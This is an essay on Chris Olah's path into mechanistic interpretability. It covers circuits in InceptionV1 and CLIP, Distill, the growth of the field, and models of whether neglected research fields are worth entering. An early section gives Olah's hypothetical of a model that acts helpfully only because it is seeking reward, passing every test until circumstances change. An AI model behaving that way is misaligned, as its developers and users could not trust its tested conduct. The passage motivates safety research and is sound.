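# Chris Olah on entering a neglected research field: early interpretability and the choice of alignment problems

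## Chris Olah, interpretability and the 2021 interviews

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Chris Olah has worked on it since the early 2010s, at Google, OpenAI and, since 2021, Anthropic, an AI company he co-founded. When he began, he knew of only a few other people working on it.

In August 2021 Olah described how he came to interpretability in two long interviews for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address pressing global problems. Rob Wiblin, then its head of research, interviewed him. *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (episode 107, 4 August) covers what Olah and his colleagues had found inside networks, whether their methods could cope with much larger ones, and what Anthropic planned to do. *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (episode 108,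 11 August) covers his career, his efforts to get researchers to explain their results better, and his advice on choosing what to work on. That advice fills only a few paragraphs of the transcript and is hard to judge without some idea of what he had chosen to study.

### Why nobody knows how a neural network works

Programmers write the instructions in ordinary software, so at least one person once knew what each instruction was for. This approach has not worked for some tasks, such as recognising the objects in a photograph, which people tried for years to write programs to do with little success.

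A neural network avoids the difficulty. An image classifier, for example, takes in the pixel values of a photograph, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic containing millions of adjustable numbers, and outputs a label such as "dog". Engineers choose the layout of the layers and let an automatic procedure, called training, set the numbers. Training runs the network on an example whose answer is known, measures the error, shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats with the next example. The result is a program in the form of a very long list of numbers. It works, often better than anything people managed to write by hand, but nobody can say what its steps are because nobody designed them.

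Olah finds this bizarre. He told 80,000 Hours that in any other area, one would expect making a machine that builds your system for you to be harder than building the system yourself. With neural networks, people can use only the method that sounds harder. He said the question of what was going on inside these networks had "really hooked" him at 19 and that he could not get it out of his head.

Olah was motivated by safety as well as curiosity. He told 80,000 Hours that the tests developers run before releasing a system cover only the cases somebody thought to include. A system could also pass every test for a bad reason. His example is a model that was rewarded for helpful behaviour in training and behaves helpfully because its underlying algorithm aims at the reward. Its makers would see nothing wrong until circumstances changed and helpful behaviour no longer led to reward. This is one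 form of the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and not harmfully. If researchers could read the algorithm itself, they might catch faults that nobody had thought to test for.

### Neurons, features and circuits

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, a small calculation that takes in several numbers and puts out one. Every connection into a neuron has a weight, which is one of the numbers that training adjusts. With inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, the neuron computes

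w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where b is one more adjustable number. In many networks the neuron then replaces a negative result with zero. Researchers say that a neuron "fires" when its output is high. If the weight between two neurons is positive, activity in the earlier one pushes the later one up; if it is negative, the earlier one inhibits the later one.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve, a change of colour or a patch of fur. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them, which together carry out one computation. Olah compares neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions. A reader who knows what the variables stand for can start to follow the code.

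The example he gave Wiblin comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that his group studied closely. Part of the network detects dogs' heads through two pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway runs through several layers, and each layer combines simpler features from earlier layers into a better detector for that direction. The pathways also inhibit each other throughout, because a dog's head cannot face both ways at once and evidence for one direction therefore counts against the other. They finally merge into a single detector that fires for a dog's head facing either way. Olah's group worked out this algorithm from the network's weights, which were produced by training rather than written by a person.

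To do that, they first had to find out what each neuron responded to. Researchers had long looked at the weights in a network's first layer, which are easy to interpret because they connect directly to the red, green and blue values of the image. In deeper layers, the weights connect one unknown quantity to another. One way to identify a neuron is to run many pictures through the network and collect those that make it fire. Olah's group relied heavily on a different method, feature visualisation, which starts from an image and gradually alters it to make a chosen neuron fire more strongly. Everything in the resulting image is there because it raised the neuron's output, whereas photographs that make the neuron fire may also contain things that merely happen to accompany the feature.

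Olah had a demanding standard for understanding a circuit. For some small parts of a network, he said, the researchers could set all the weights to zero, write in new ones by hand from their explanation alone, and get a working replacement that they could splice back into the original. That is much stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible story about what a neuron seems to do, but it was available only on a small scale. In 2021 the largest circuit anyone had examined this carefully had about 50,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

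Olah called this style of work mechanistic interpretability because it explains a network part by part, as one would explain a mechanism. Other interpretability researchers had different goals. Some made saliency maps, which highlight the regions of an image that mattered most to a classifier's answer, and others measured whether an explanation helped users predict what a system would do.

Olah said that a feature usually corresponds to one neuron, but that some features seem to be spread over combinations of neurons, and some neurons respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such cases persuaded much of the field that networks tangle their features together, and many researchers began training a second model to separate them. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, now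 argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they misread the early evidence. He blames most of the apparent tangle in InceptionV1 on design faults in its later layers and on weak tools, and reports that ordinary design improvements make 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He offers this account as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, the simple 2021 approach of reading a network neuron by neuron was sounder than many of its practitioners came to think.

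### From Nielsen's seminar to Anthropic

Olah has no university degree. In 2012 he won a two-year fellowship that left him free to work on what he liked, and he spent about the first year on 3D printers. He then came to neural networks through Michael Nielsen, an acquaintance in Toronto who was writing a textbook on them and held seminars to practise for it. Nielsen treated Olah more or less as a graduate student for six months or a year. When Olah started, Alex Krizhevsky's image-recognition results of 2012 had just shown what networks with many layers could do, and the field was about to grow very fast.

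Olah began writing to laboratories to ask if he could visit, and gave talks on some modest results of his own. After he gave a talk at Google, the engineer Jeff Dean offered him an internship, which ended up lasting two years. Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, then had about 30 people. Olah contributed a little to other projects there but spent most of his effort trying to see what was happening inside networks. By his account, a lot of what he tried did not work very well.

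The first result to attract wide attention was DeepDream, in 2015. Alex Mordvintsev, another researcher at Google, had found that altering an image to make a whole layer of neurons fire strongly filled it with dog-like creatures and lurid colours. Olah heard him give a talk about it and dropped everything else he was doing. The images became famous for their strangeness, but the method could also reveal something about the network. When the researchers used it to generate an image of a barbell from the network, the barbell came with arms attached, so the network could identify barbells correctly while partly relying on the arms. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues had not really understood at the time what they had discovered. Feature visualisation, a more exact tool, later grew out of DeepDream.

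After several years at Google, Olah had a definite and, in his word, "idiosyncratic" idea of how to do interpretability. He wanted a group to pursue it, and he wanted to share the work publicly while it was in progress. He, his manager and Dean agreed that Google was probably not the best place for this. Olah moved to OpenAI and founded the Clarity team, which worked on what its members called the circuits agenda, the attempt to understand a neural network completely by working out its features and the connections between them. The team published its introduction to circuits in March 2020. An article on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, followed a year later. The researchers had found neurons in CLIP that responded to a subject in several forms. One fired for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name.

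Olah left OpenAI in December 2020, and in 2021 he and several former colleagues launched Anthropic to work on the safety of large models. At the time of the interviews, the company had 17 employees and no office. For years, its interpretability team aimed to fully explain a network's mechanisms, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards research that could help safety work either immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

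### How few people worked on it

When Wiblin asked about the early days at Google Brain, Olah said very few people were thinking about the insides of networks. He named Matthew Zeiler, who "did a little bit of work" and then more or less stopped, and Mordvintsev, who became a close collaborator.

This is one participant's memory of a period six or more years earlier, not a systematic count. Olah added that feature visualisation built on other people's work, so the true number was larger than three. The general picture is still believable, because deep learning was a small field then and most people in it were trying to make networks perform better, which brought visible results much sooner.

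By 2021 interpretability had plenty of researchers, but very few of them were trying to read algorithms off the weights of a network, as Olah was. He told 80,000 Hours that a large field had grown up around the attempt to understand neural networks, much of it using approaches unlike his own, which he still called "a pretty niche thing". When Wiblin asked which conferences or social events a newcomer should go to, Olah had none to suggest for circuits research and mentioned an online chat group and Twitter. He had wanted to organise a gathering, but the pandemic had made that difficult.

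People who give advice on careers and charity call this kind of emptiness neglectedness, meaning how few people currently work on a problem or how little money is spent on it. Neglectedness is separate from whether the problem matters and from its tractability, which is how much progress a given increase in effort would bring.

Neglectedness still matters, because one more person can make a large difference in a field where few people work. The tenth person to take up a problem may well find something that the other nine would have missed for years. Once thousands are working on it, a newcomer will more often find something that a colleague would soon have found. In 2021, for example, Olah said of interpretability that anyone who looked carefully inside a neural network would probably discover something that nobody had seen before.

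But researchers also avoid problems for good reasons. In the second interview, Wiblin suggested to Olah that people who passed over a neglected problem may have been right that it is too hard, or that solving it would not matter much. From outside, an empty field looks the same whether others overlooked it or considered it and sensibly went elsewhere.

Olah's own history does not settle the matter, partly because he gives obsession with the question, rather than the field's neglect, as his reason for starting interpretability research. In 2021, when Wiblin asked him how to be a successful researcher, he compared research to a market in which one can do well by backing ideas that others undervalue, and described his own work as a bet of that kind. By then he had been at it for about eight years and the bet was going well, so it is easy to see more calculation in the original choice than there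 was. The comparison may still be good advice for someone choosing a field now, but that depends on when a lack of competitors is a reason to enter one.

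## Judging whether an unpopular problem is undervalued

Olah gave his reasons for entering a neglected field in three passages across the two interviews, but never combined them into a single argument. The passages are about research as a market, uncommon combinations of skills, and how much remained to be found inside neural networks.

### Olah's argument, reconstructed

Olah compares researchers to investors who put their time into ideas. If an idea works and nobody else gets there first, they receive a reward, such as more resources for the next project. He told 80,000 Hours that he saw roughly two ways to invest that time. A researcher can join work that everyone already considers important and help finish it a little sooner. Olah thinks bringing an important result forward by a week or a month is valuable. A researcher can also try to "beat the market" by working on something that most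 of the community underrates, which is what Olah tries to do much of the time.

Olah gave two reasons why someone might succeed at finding an undervalued problem. One is having unusual goals. A person who cares about AI safety or animal welfare will want some results that most researchers are not interested in pursuing. The other is having an insight that few people share. Olah's was that people could really understand neural networks if they put enough energy into it, which he called a big bet that most others were not making. Relying on unusual goals is safer because it does not require anyone else to be mistaken. An insight like Olah's implies that well-informed colleagues have misjudged what is possible, so it needs evidence.

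A particular person might get further than others because of an unusual combination of skills. Many of Olah's early contributions to machine learning were illustrations of difficult ideas. He was neither an exceptional artist nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but for a while he may have been the best in the world at the two together. Society trains many people to excel at a few standard skills, so competition in those is stiff, but useful combinations often have hardly any competitors. Wiblin remarked that the number of possible combinations is enormous. Olah agreed but saw this as a difficulty, since picking a useful one takes judgement.

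A longer version of this exchange appears in 80,000 Hours' *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025). Wiblin raised the common complaint that when someone works between disciplines, neither department regards them as one of its own. Olah answered that his drawings were a contribution to machine learning, made for people in machine learning, and that only the skills behind them were unusual. His favourite example, which he warned he might be getting slightly wrong, was Richard Feynman. Other physicists used one standard set of tools for hard integrals. Feynman didn't know those tools well and used different ones, which were no better in general but could solve problems that the usual methods had already failed to solve.

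In his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah said interpretability felt like a very early science with "so much low-hanging fruit". He said this after years of tool-building and failed attempts, so a field can be empty for some time before discoveries in it become easy. He expected more from work on language models, or on recurring patterns and larger structures in networks, than from most other directions.

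The overall argument is that an unpopular field is worth entering for someone who has a reason to value it more than others do, has skills that the people around it lack, and enters while there is still plenty to find.

Wiblin objected that the people who stay away from a problem may be right about it. He also suggested an answer, which is to have an insight that they have missed, perhaps because there are too many ideas for anyone to examine them all. Olah said that if the problem then proves important, neglected and easy to make progress on, "you have it made". Asked whether he had struck gold with interpretability, he said he thought so, but that others might disagree and "the jury's still a little out on how valuable it is".

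Olah was most afraid that his methods would not work on much larger networks. He was relatively optimistic that they would, which he said might mean a probability above 50%, and then called himself "slightly delusionally optimistic". Wiblin pointed out that the person leading an approach will nearly always think well of it. Olah said this was why he wanted a portfolio of research agendas, so that nobody would have to count on any one of them.

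A research agenda has to meet a lower standard when it is part of a portfolio. If enough people are already working on the approach most likely to succeed, another person may do more good on one that will probably fail. But researchers who follow their own interests will not necessarily spread out this way.

### How credit can keep people out of a good problem

An investor who spots an undervalued company can buy its shares and profit when others recognize its value. Researchers receive much of their reward as credit (citations, jobs and prizes), so someone who takes up an undervalued problem may or may not be rewarded for it.

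In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray images or guess and build models, and everyone agrees that the X-ray method gives each chemist the better chance. If every chemist therefore chooses it, nobody tries model-building, and the community won't find the structure if only model-building would have worked.

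Kitcher describes each method by its chance of success when n people work on it. In one version this chance is

P(n) = c(1 − e^(−kn)),

where c is the ceiling, the chance of success with unlimited workers, and k sets how quickly extra people help. Each new person adds less than the one before. With enough people available, the community does best to put some of them on the method with the lower ceiling.

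He then supposes that the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of the prize, so each person's chance of winning is P(n)/n. That chance falls as more people use the method, until a chemist does better to switch to another. Under some conditions, this selfish community comes close to the ideal division of labour and does much better than the one whose members all chose the most promising method.

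In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens uses similar reasoning to explain why science credits a discovery only to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. He thinks the rule benefits society by distributing effort among research programmes, and that it works especially well where a second success would add little to the first.

But credit can also keep people on popular problems, as an example with invented figures shows. Kitcher's methods are rivals for a single goal and cannot both succeed, whereas this example applies his formula to two separate problems and assumes that solving either would be equally valuable. A newcomer has to choose between them. The popular problem has 60 people working on it and a success chance of 0.9(1 − e^(−0.05n)). The niche problem has two people and a success chance of 0.2(1 − e^(−0.05n)).

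| | Popular problem | Niche |
|---|---|---|
| People already there | 60 | 2 |
| Chance of success without the newcomer | 0.855 | 0.019 |
| Chance of success with the newcomer | 0.857 | 0.028 |
| What the newcomer adds | 0.0022 | 0.0088 |
| Credit the newcomer can expect | 0.0141 | 0.0093 |

The newcomer would add four times as much on the niche problem but can expect about 50% more credit on the popular one, because credit depends on the average contribution rather than the marginal one. On the popular problem, the newcomer gets an equal share of a success that the other 60 people would very probably have achieved anyway. Of the newcomer's expected credit of 0.0141, only 0.0022 is new, and the rest comes out of the other people's shares.

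With these figures, no one choosing a problem for the expected credit would work in the niche. Someone working there alone could expect credit of 0.0098, compared with 0.0137 as the 63rd person on the popular problem. A planner who wanted to solve as many problems as possible would instead put about 47 of the 63 people on the popular problem and 16 in the niche.

The answer depends on the niche's ceiling, which is 0.2 in the example. If the ceiling is below about 0.05, the newcomer would add more to the popular problem, and the crowd is right to stay there. If it is above about 0.30, the niche also offers more credit, and ambitious people should soon arrive without any special insight. Olah's undervalued problem falls between these figures, where a newcomer would do more good than in the crowd but get less credit. Wiblin's objection is, in effect, that the true ceiling may be below 0.05.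 A rough estimate is enough to answer him, because the newcomer would still do more good in the niche if the ceiling were only a third of 0.2.

The result also depends on early workers making good progress. Kitcher considers a second type of problem, on which a few people achieve almost nothing, but progress speeds up once enough people join and then levels off. If the niche follows his formula for this type and levels off at 60 people, the third person adds only about 0.0008, which is less than the newcomer would add to the popular problem. Kitcher notes that a lone maverick may gain nothing by switching to such a problem, and that several people may have to move together, for example when the head of a laboratory changes direction and takes the group along. Someone considering an empty field therefore needs to know whether one person can make progress alone. In interpretability one person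 could at least find things, since anybody with access to a trained network could study its neurons.

Philosophers have disputed several assumptions behind these models. Romero argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that Kitcher and Strevens assume findings will replicate, even though rewarding only the first discoverer discourages replication. Rubin and Schneider argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2020) that the favourable view of the priority rule overlooks how news of a discovery spreads through a community. This could matter a great deal in a niche field, because researchers get little credit for results that few people hear about.

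The most serious difficulty in choosing a field is that nobody knows how much it could achieve at best. Kitcher admits that giving scientists exact probabilities is an idealisation, but defends it as a tidier version of the rough judgements they already make. Michael Weisberg, who with Ryan Muldoon has criticised the Kitcher and Strevens models, instead describes research approaches in his project description *Division of Cognitive Labor* as points in a landscape whose heights scientists learn only by exploring it. This resembles interpretability in the early 2010s better than a model with known odds does. If hardly anyone has explored an area, both other people's low opinion of it and a newcomer's high opinion may rest on very little evidence.

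### Whether unusual bets pay

The best evidence on actual scientists comes from biomedical chemistry. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) used about 6.5 million abstracts from the medical database MEDLINE to build a network of chemicals, linking two chemicals whenever the same article dealt with both. This let them sort the links published between 1983 and 2008 by whether they repeated a known connection, joined two known chemicals for the first time, or involved a chemical new to the network.

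Repeats made up 85.8% of the links, new connections between known chemicals 12.4%, and links to new chemicals 1.8%. These proportions barely changed over the period, even though the number of unexplored links for each known one rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Most of the unexplored links were probably worthless, but Foster and colleagues still concluded that scientists were not taking full advantage of the opportunities.

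The unusual papers were cited more on average once published. Those with only familiar links received a mean of 8.38 citations, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. Citation counts for the unusual papers also varied more, and some received very few. Foster and colleagues calculated how often an unusual project would have to succeed to match the expected citations of a conventional one. A project seeking a new link would have to be at least 76% as likely as a conventional project to lead to a publication (8.38 divided by 11.00), and one introducing a new chemical at least 65% as likely. They thought real success rates were probably lower and concluded that, for someone who wants citations, the extra reward does not make up for the risk.

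That conclusion rests on a guess about how often unusual projects succeed. The break-even figures are firm, but the study did not measure the success rate, because a database of publications does not contain the projects that failed. Foster and colleagues also looked at winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry and found more new chemicals and new connections in their articles than in those of typical scientists. They suggest that scientists take as many risks as they do because they hope for extraordinary recognition. But prize winners are people whose risks paid off, so the comparison cannot show how many others took equally bold risks and failed. A new connection between two chemicals is also a much smaller departure from existing research than a new field.

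Changing fields seems to reduce the impact of a scientist's research. Dashun Wang of Northwestern University and colleagues measured how far each new work departed from its authors' earlier research, and found a "pivot penalty" in which impact declines as scientists move further from their past focus. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praises the data and the broad applicability of the method, but thinks the paper includes too little about the benefits of pivoting and about other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards.

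The penalty concerns work that is new to the researcher, whereas Foster and colleagues studied work that was new to the field. Olah's choice was unusual for the field, but he was about 20 and had published nothing that he would have to leave behind. An experienced scientist moving into an equally empty area might face both the risk of unusual work and the penalty for leaving a speciality. Olah's point about skills suggests that such a scientist could reduce the penalty by choosing a new field where their old expertise is still useful and few people have it.

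The pull of established fields may be getting stronger. In January 2026, James Evans, one of Foster's co-authors, and colleagues published a study of 41 million research papers. *Risky Business*, an article from FQxI, which supports research in foundational physics, reports their finding that researchers who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who did not and advanced faster in their careers. They also found that AI tools favoured well-tried fields over new ideas, according to the article. If so, a field may stay empty partly because AI tools have less to work with there, which has little to do with whether its problems are worth solving.

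In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), Evans proposes changing who carries the risk, either by rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs once did, or by funding people rather than projects so that they can spread risk across their own work. Olah had the second kind of support, first from his fellowship and then from Google. Someone who needs several publications within two years to keep a job would take a much greater risk by working on the same problem.

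### Checks to make before entering

The first step is to write down the insight, which should be a claim that informed people doubt or have not considered, along with a result that would show it to be wrong. "Few people work on this" does not count, because everyone can see that. Olah's claim that people can understand neural networks meets this standard on a small scale. If his group's explanation of a circuit had been wrong, the weights they wrote by hand from it would not have worked. That test could not show whether understanding networks would make AI safer, so a person in his position would have needed a separate reason to believe that.

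The next step is to ask people who know the area why they chose not to work in it. Someone who tried the problem and can name the obstacle gives evidence that work on it can achieve only so much. If people stayed away because the work would be hard to publish or would not lead to a job, that explains why the field is empty but doesn't show that the problem is a bad one. "I never thought about it" is little evidence either way. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Olah suggests interviewing researchers about how they pick problems and trying to state the strongest version of a neighbouring research school's view.

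In the 80,000 Hours compilation, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defends the habit of dismissing strange ideas, since many are bad and most people do well to ignore them. He thinks the habit is a problem for someone whose whole aim is to achieve something exceptional, though even that person doesn't have time to examine every odd idea. Karnofsky researches an idea before making a big bet on it, and keeps track over the years of which kinds of people and strange ideas turned out to be right.

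Olah says his most useful exercise is to write down a list of research ideas, have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss any disagreements with the mentor. Testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher learns only a few times a year whether a choice was good. A mentor's ratings are less reliable than an experiment, but a mentor can rate a whole list in an afternoon. *Research Taste Exercises* also recommends watching what happens when other people try an idea from one's list, which gives the researcher a real result without running the experiment.

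Mentors belong to the same community whose judgement the researcher hopes to beat, so a low score alone should not rule out an idea. The AI researcher Christian Szegedy told Olah that most of his own errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected, and that most of his best work was on ideas that everybody at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias: researchers who ignored their mentors and failed are seldom asked for advice. A mentor's reasons are therefore more useful than the score. If the mentor raises an obstacle the researcher had not considered, the idea needs more work. If the researcher already has an answer to it, the disagreement may be the insight that the bet requires, and a small experiment can often test it.

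Olah suggests that newcomers first help with someone else's project in the area, which teaches them what the problems are like without a long commitment. He also advises them not to force themselves to work on something unexciting because it seems important, since people are much less effective that way. For those who enter the field, he recommends setting aside a week or two every year or two to list the most promising alternatives and ask which they would choose if starting from scratch.

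## Working with few colleagues and helping a field grow

Olah could spend years on an unpopular problem because other people paid him and vouched for him. He had left university to support an acquaintance whom the police wrongly accused of making bombs, and he was working on 3D printers when he won the Thiel Fellowship, which funds ambitious projects by people under 20. The fellowship paid him $100,000, but he told 80,000 Hours that the endorsement was worth more than the money. The adults in his life had not supported his unusual plans until an outside organization backed him.

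The fellowship also gave him time for a project he later abandoned, free design software that he thought could bring 3D printers to everyone. In 2012 or 2013 he described it at a dinner with Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, a friend who was then a graduate student and now runs Anthropic. Karnofsky answered that the project did not seem valuable but would teach him useful skills. Olah was annoyed, and took a few years to agree completely. By the time his main collaborator on the project dropped out, Nielsen's seminar had given him a question he cared about more.

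Lacking a degree hindered Olah's research less than the rest of his life. He spent about a week writing an email to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who accepted him as a doctoral student. Olah never took up the place. But almost all US visas require a degree, so he spent the fellowship in Canada rather than in the San Francisco Bay Area, where he might have found more company. He later got a visa for people of "extraordinary ability". He had also underestimated how much easier university makes it to form friendships and romantic relationships. At Google, even the other interns were doctoral students quite a bit older than he was. When he tried to make friends with doctoral students, some assumed he had a doctorate and asked to be his intern.

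When people ask Olah about taking this route, he tells almost all of them to go to university instead. The exceptions are people who can support themselves and have already carried out a large project without anyone pushing them.

### Failed methods and a sceptical colleague

Olah told 80,000 Hours about two of the methods he had tried and given up. One can picture a network's layers as bending and stretching a cloud of data points until the different classes separate. Olah tried to study this bending with topology, the mathematics of shapes that stretch without tearing, but the approach worked only on trivially small systems. He also tried dimensionality reduction. A layer of 500 neurons describes each image with 500 numbers, and this technique compresses them to two or three so that a person can see the images on a map. That did not work very well for him either.

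Both methods treat a layer as a whole, and neither shows what any particular weight is for. He settled on finding out what each neuron does and how the neurons connect, an approach he called "almost stupidly simple". He said it was often obvious in retrospect why the earlier attempts had failed, but he had to make them first.

DeepDream brought Olah a lot of attention when he could do little with it. Researchers were excited for a month or two. Psychologists and neuroscientists wrote to ask whether the images could explain what people see on psychedelic drugs, but he did not follow this up. He compares DeepDream to someone first noticing, before the microscope existed, that a distorted piece of glass makes parts of things look larger. By the time his group had feature visualisation, most of the attention had gone.

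Some colleagues doubted that the work was worth doing. Many years before the 2021 interviews, a colleague whom Olah respected told him that all interpretability research was "bullshit", and the remark stayed with him. Olah (2023) repeated it in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk to other researchers. He guessed that quite a few people might agree and invited doubters to discuss it with him afterwards.

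Olah thought such sceptics had noticed a real problem, because researchers had not worked out what interpretability meant. He responded by studying pieces of a network, called circuits, that were small enough that he could check every claim about them with basic mathematics. He compared circuits to the axioms of mathematics. People need not discuss every network in terms of circuits, but they could settle a disputed claim by reducing it to circuits. This work was slow, and his group wrote two papers on the neurons that detect curves alone.

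A successful prediction is another kind of check. If some neurons in CLIP respond to written names as well as to pictures, a written label might fool the model. When somebody stuck a note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP did identify the apple as an iPod.

Checks like these can show that a claim is true, but researchers also disagreed about which claims were worth making. Olah, who credits the idea to Tom McGrath, called interpretability a pre-paradigmatic science. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In Kuhn's account, researchers in a mature science share a paradigm, meaning they agree on which questions are important, how to answer them and how to recognise a valid answer. Before a paradigm exists, rival schools give different answers and often have trouble communicating. For example, some early researchers of electricity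 concentrated on how charges repel each other, and others on currents. Olah reads Kuhn as caring most about which phenomena each school chose to study. The circuits school studies features and the connections between them.

People in a field without its own standards tend to borrow them from a neighbouring field. Researchers trained in machine learning wanted a number that measures how interpretable a model is. Specialists in human-computer interaction wanted to test whether explanations help users. Olah wanted falsifiable claims about a network. His group presented many of its results as pictures. Some people found this unscientific because they were used to graphs of a few summary numbers. He replied that seeing cells through a microscope for the first time was also a qualitative result, and a very important one.

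Working in such a field is risky for a newcomer. Referees from another school may reject sound work because it answers a question they do not ask. Olah helped start a journal to deal with this problem. Friendly referees may also accept weak work because they share its assumptions. Olah insists on claims that could turn out to be false, which offers some protection against this.

### Distill

Academic machine learning mostly rewarded conference papers that reported record scores on benchmarks, which are standard performance tests. Interpretability papers rarely do that. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which another writer prepared in discussion with Olah while he led the Clarity team, describes the journal Distill as his remedy. Olah called it an adaptor between unusual work and the traditional system. Distill published explanations of existing ideas, visual studies of networks and interactive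 diagrams, but it was meant to look enough like an ordinary journal for universities to count its articles in hiring and promotion.

By 2021 he thought that much of this reasoning had been wrong. He had assumed that people would write more good explanations if they got academic credit for them. He came to believe that good explanations are rare mainly because they are so hard to write, and that the people who write them do so because they strongly want to. He estimated that a good tutorial takes five times as much effort as a typical paper, so even if a university counts the two equally, a researcher would get five times as much credit per hour by writing papers.

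Olah had also expected Distill's status as a journal to change how institutions judged the work. But flexible institutions judged unusual work on its merits wherever it appeared, and traditional ones found Distill too strange to count. Only a small group in between cared whether a journal had published the work.

Running Distill was also more political than Olah expected. Some people thought it corrupt that he and his colleagues published in their own journal. He explained that few people made interactive articles, and most of them helped run Distill or knew someone who did. This explains the overlap but does not fully answer the complaint, because a journal can lend credibility to unfamiliar work only if outsiders trust its editors to judge it independently.

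Distill (2021) announced a hiatus on 2 July, nearly six weeks before 80,000 Hours released the interview in which Olah gave this verdict. The editors had become less sure that running a journal was better than encouraging authors to self-publish, and they complained of "structural friction".

Olah still thought the journal had been useful as an example of what an explanation could be and as a place to experiment with publishing. In one experiment, researchers spent months writing short papers in response to a controversial article, in place of ordinary peer review. In another, Distill collected series of small articles that each built on the last. The circuits articles appeared this way from March 2020 to April 2021, so the group could publish each step without waiting for a complete theory.

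### Making it easier to join

The circuits articles gave newcomers worked examples. OpenAI built a website called Microscope to show what makes each neuron fire in several standard image models. Interpretability researchers can study exactly the same network, so anyone who doubted a claim about a neuron could check the evidence on its page without training a model or owning expensive computers.

According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah also hoped to recruit people from outside machine learning, namely neuroscientists and systems biologists (who study how proteins and other parts of a cell work together). They already knew how to trace circuits and judge evidence about them. Interpretability could offer them funding, much easier experiments and plenty of undiscovered results.

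He also had a general argument that clear explanation affects how large a field can become. Suppose that each of n researchers spends e hours a year explaining their own work and u hours understanding the work of each colleague. Together they spend

ne + n(n − 1)u

hours. The time spent on explaining grows in proportion to n, but the time spent on understanding grows roughly with its square. If each researcher has B hours a year for reading, everyone can keep up with everyone else only while (n − 1)u is no more than B, so the field can have at most 1 + B/u members. With 100 hours for reading and two hours per colleague, for instance, the limit is 51 people. If better writing cuts the two hours to one, it rises to 101. Beyond the limit, Olah expects people to specialise and the field to split.

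### From about ten people to hundreds

The available figures for the field's growth are rough estimates that Wiblin made in passing in two interviews for 80,000 Hours. In his 2021 interview with Olah, he supposed that about ten people were working on circuits, and Olah did not correct him. In his 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, he said that hundreds of people were now contributing to a project that had been quite small four years earlier. Taken literally, that is at least a twentyfold increase, but Wiblin did not say whether he was counting students on their first projects.

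Nanda had mentored about 50 people in those four years. Seven of them were working at leading AI companies, and several others had gone into government or regulation. Most of the people he mentors come through MATS, an AI safety training programme. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field and its name, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe MATS as a key way into the field since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. They also report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability.

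The field gained academic venues more slowly. Until mid-2023, most of its researchers shared their work on blogs, internet forums and chat groups or at invitation-only workshops, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. In 2024, researchers in the field held a workshop at ICML, a major machine learning conference. But in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei mentions reports that ICML had rejected a very popular workshop on the subject for what looked like a pretext, though he was not sure they were true.

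Amodei wrote that people work on interpretability at several of the major AI companies, a few companies that specialise in it, nonprofits and universities, and that some work independently. He gave no head count. He also wrote that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups, and he urged neuroscientists to join the field, as Olah had urged them to some years before. Goodfire, where Cammarata works, is one of the specialist companies still active in 2026.

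### Whether the field was neglected

Few people shared Olah's method, but many others were trying to understand neural networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that when he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, machine learning research focused mostly on image classification, and interpretability research mostly on saliency maps. He wanted a term that distinguished circuits from saliency maps, which a growing number of researchers distrusted. Saphra and Wiegreffe call his approach crucial and novel within computer vision.

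In language, by contrast, researchers had been publishing studies of how networks represent grammar and other linguistic structure since 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject in 2018, and it quickly became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics conferences. In 2020, the year of the first circuits article, the association gave interpretability its own track at its main conference. By then these researchers had linked individual neurons to sentiment, syntax and bias, and had often tested the links by altering the neurons.

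When Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, many people were already working on interpreting them. Olah acknowledged this to 80,000 Hours, saying it was wonderful that so many people studied the model BERT and calling himself an amateur in the area. He thought his method was different. Much of the existing work started with a linguistic property that someone considered important and looked for it in the network. He preferred to start with the neurons and see what was there, because people are bad at guessing what they will find. About 5% of the last layer of CLIP, for example, turned out to deal with geography, which he said he would not have guessed "in a hundred years".

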